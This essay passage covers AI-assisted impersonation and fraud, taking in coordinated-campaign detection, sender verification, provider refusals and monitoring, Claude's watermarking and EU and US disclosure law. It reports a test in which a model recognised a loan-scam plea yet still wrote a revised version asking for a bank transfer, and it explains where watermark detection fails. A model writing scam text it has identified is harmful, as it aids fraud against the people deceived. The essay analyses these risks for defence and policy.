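The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes a case in which someone contacted more than 30 real estate agents at one company. Each message came from a different account, asked about a different property and used different words, but every conversation ended with the same request to join a video meeting. Agents hear from strangers all day, so no single message would have looked suspicious, and only someone who could compare the conversations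 would have seen the pattern. Proofpoint, which reported the case, sells software that looks for such requests, so its claim that older filters are failing deserves some caution, but the example is useful even if that claim is overstated.

| Evidence | What it may indicate | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A high AI-detector score | A model wrote or edited the text | Translation, proofreading or simple second-language English |
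| Unusual dialect | Very little | Speakers differ by region, age and situation |
| Many new accounts that log in from one device | One operator | A library or a shared household |
| Posts within minutes of each other | Coordination | Breaking news |
| Different stories that end in the same unusual request | A common plan | An open petition campaign |

Several signs of coordination together are much stronger evidence than any one alone. Accounts might share a device because it's a library computer, but that probably wouldn't explain why 40 new accounts on it all urge people to close the same clinic. OpenAI could connect and ban the accounts behind its Chinese and Iranian cases partly because it saw the operators' requests, which a forum can't see.

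Unusual dialect is poor evidence of impersonation because honest people also write in unusual ways. A moderator who expects "real" African American English to use "ain't" at a certain rate may ban a speaker who uses it less, or one from a city whose dialect the moderator doesn't know. Polished English is also poor evidence, since the people with the most reason to polish their writing include those whom readers would otherwise judge for their mistakes. A platform that punishes both would put many honest users at risk however they write.

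### Recipients: confirming the sender

Misspellings and stiff phrases used to be useful warning signs of email scams. Many scammers wrote in a second language or sent the same clumsy template to thousands of people. The Hacker News reports that AI can now supply fluent text in any language, a matching writing style and signature, and a fake history of earlier messages.

A familiar tone is weaker evidence that an email is real when AI can imitate that tone. Suppose 90% of a manager's real emails sound like her. If only 1% of fake ones did, a familiar tone would be 90 times as likely in a real email as in a fake one. If 60% of fakes did, this likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, and the tone would be little reason to trust the email. Mistakes don't prove fraud either, because real managers also make typos on their phones.

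The invoice scam that Microsoft reported in August showed that good imitation isn't necessary. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email fraud in 2025, with reported losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. These figures include fraud that didn't involve AI.

The most reliable response is to confirm the request through a second channel. An accounts clerk who receives an urgent invoice can call her manager at the number in the staff directory and ask whether she approved it. This works however good the writing is, because someone who has forged an email, or even taken over the email account, usually doesn't control the manager's phone. Replying to the email or calling a number given in it doesn't confirm the request.

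Calling a number the clerk already had is safer than relying on an incoming call, because criminals can also clone voices and calling the known number doesn't depend on recognizing the voice. The method can still fail if the impostor is a partner or roommate with access to the supposed sender's phone. Iofinova and colleagues raise the same problem with cryptographic signatures, which show that a message came from someone's device but not who was using it. In such cases, it helps to meet in person or ask someone else who has seen the supposed sender.

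A company should require confirmation for every new bank account and every large payment, whether or not the email requesting it seems suspicious. Then a junior clerk doesn't have to decide whether an email sounds like the chief executive, or worry that checking will offend him.

### Providers: rules and refusals

Companies that offer language models can try to prevent misuse before anyone receives a message. Major providers' usage rules forbid deceptive impersonation, but these rules have little effect unless providers enforce them. Providers can monitor requests for signs of fraud, such as one customer asking for hundreds of messages from different invented people. This monitoring may also scan a whistleblower's draft, so providers should limit who can read flagged requests and how long they keep them.

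Models can also refuse. Iofinova and colleagues tested this with four requests, each tried once on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The requests were for an angry resignation, a confession of stealing from a friend, a letter promoting an online shop to the user's parents, and an urgent plea for a loan through an unfamiliar payment site. The researchers judged that only Claude offered meaningful safeguards. It recognized the plea for a loan as a scam, but still wrote a revised version that asked for money by bank transfer.

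The test is small, and newer models have replaced all five that it covered. It also measures something slightly different from imitation, because none of the requests asked for a named person's style. People do resign angrily and confess to stealing, so a model that refused to write such letters would fail many honest users.

A request to imitate a private person is easier to judge if the provider knows who wrote the samples. A provider could let an email assistant learn only from the signed-in user's sent folder. A chatbot can't tell whether the user wrote the emails they paste in, but it can refuse when the user says they want to deceive someone. Refusing every request for a particular style would prevent parody and keep people from getting help writing in their own voice.

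### The case that personal imitation is neglected

Iofinova and colleagues argue that researchers and lawmakers worry about fake voices and videos while overlooking fake writing. Their case rests largely on how little data, time and money imitation now takes. They cite the email assistant Panza. By one measure, it imitated people nearly as well after training on about 75 emails as after training on hundreds. Human judges thought more than half the emails from models trained on 75 examples were genuine. The training took a few hours on a graphics card that cost about $1,200.

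They also point out that an imitation harms both the person it deceives and the person it imitates. A man's former friend could use old messages to imitate his writing, then send his employer a resignation or his family a false confession. Detectors may not help him, and he may have trouble proving that he didn't write the message.

Proposals for reducing the risk include more safety training and better measurements of how much text an imitator needs. Another proposal is for websites that distribute models to enforce access controls on modified copies as well as the originals, and to mark each downloaded copy so that people can trace unauthorized ones.

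The paper answers the objection that cryptography should solve the problem by saying that people have been slow to adopt it. It also responds to the view that personal imitation adds little to existing scams, arguing that the threat is already credible enough to act on. This second argument is less convincing for mass fraud, where criminals do well with generic messages, than for revenge by someone the victim knows.

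A harder objection is that providers can't enforce their rules on open models. Anyone who downloads one can train it privately, with no company to monitor or refuse requests. Iofinova and colleagues concede that nobody can lock down the models already released. Restrictions on new models would still protect people from impostors who use whatever chatbot is convenient, but a determined impostor could use an older model.

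Restrictions could also hurt people who need anonymity, an objection the paper doesn't discuss. A dissident may prefer a model on her own laptop because no company sees what she writes. If she has to register her name to download one, that record could put her at risk. The clerk who reports rejected claims also has reason to change her style without explaining why. Safeguards against copying a particular person's style are therefore easier to defend than limits on disguising one's own.

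The criticism that this problem has been neglected is less true of research than it was in early 2025, because several groups have now measured how well models imitate private individuals, but it is still fairly accurate for the law.

### Watermarks and what they prove

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to generated text. Claude's method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several next words are suitable, a model normally uses a random number to choose among them. With the watermark, a secret key and the previous few words determine that number. Someone with the key can later check whether the word choices match the pattern it would produce.

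Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, describes a watermarking method in which a key splits the possible words into two groups and the model favors one group. Claude's watermark differs because it doesn't favor any word overall. A word with a 70% chance of being chosen still comes up about 70% of the time, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*.

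Suppose a word matches the key by chance half the time. In a text with 20 such choices, 13 or more matches would happen by chance about 13% of the time. In a text with 200 choices, 130 or more matches would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. The share of matches is 65% in both cases, but only the longer text provides strong evidence.

Short messages are a weak spot for watermarking. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters of the European code on marking AI content set a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts. A fake approval from a chief executive may be only 20 words long, well below that threshold.

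Stan and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) both warned that human writing could carry an AI watermark after Claude had only cleaned it up. Anthropic replied the day after Stan's article that the watermark affects only the words Claude chooses, so a few grammar corrections may leave too little to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a letter that a person wrote in English and Claude translated into German can carry the full watermark.

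According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a mark means that Claude may have processed the text, not that Claude originally wrote it. A missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, since it may be short, heavily edited or from another company's model. Anthropic's list of models that add watermarks now runs from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic offers text detection only to selected organizations, including police forces, newsrooms and schools.

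The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user, which is sensible because one that did would expose whistleblowers as well as scammers. The clerk could still be identified if she used her employer's account and the company kept records of what she typed.

### Lawmakers: the rules in December 2026

The European Union's main rules on disclosing AI text are in Article 50 of its AI Act. They took effect on August 2, 2026, except that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generative systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output. The other disclosure duties were not delayed, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms. All the duties in the table now apply. A "deployer" is a person or organization that uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

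| Duty | Who has it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system | Providers | A message that a person copies from a chatbot and sends |
| Put machine-readable marks in generated text | Providers | Standard editing, or changes that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | Text, because the definition covers only images, audio and video |
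| Disclose AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility |

A provider that fails to mark its output faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

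The editing exception is hard to apply to style transfer. A formal rewrite can replace nearly every word and still keep the meaning, so one could argue that it substantially alters the text or that it doesn't. Providers can avoid this question by marking such rewrites anyway, as Anthropic does.

These rules do little about the misuses of style. The European Commission (2026) says text counts as published only if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, so the duty to disclose published text doesn't cover an email to one employee faked to look like it's from a manager. An Italian newspaper may not have to label a column by an invented journalist if it edits the column and takes responsibility for it, even if the editor has been fooled about the author. If the lobbyist did label his post as AI-generated, readers might still believe a nurse had used AI to write it.

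Article 50 of the Act requires only disclosure of AI use. It does not ban imitating someone's writing style in text meant to inform the public, though Iofinova and colleagues read the Act as doing so, and it does not give the imitated person a right to have the imitation removed.

Laws against fraud and impersonation are more useful here because they usually don't depend on how someone produced the words. Section 528.5 of California's penal code makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. That can cover a forged confession, whether or not a model wrote it. A US Federal Trade Commission rule forbids posing as a representative of a business. Iofinova and colleagues note that a 2024 Microsoft report endorsed this rule and called for more laws against AI impersonation, but didn't mention the impersonation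 of particular people, such as a victim's friends or relatives. California's AB 2602, on digital replicas of people, covers voices and likenesses but not writing styles.

Lawmakers could give people a quick way to have harmful forgeries in their name removed and to claim damages from whoever made them. Such a law could exempt parody and would not require anonymous writers to identify themselves. A duty to disclose every use of AI would be worse, because honest second-language writers would have to label their emails, while scammers would ignore the rule.
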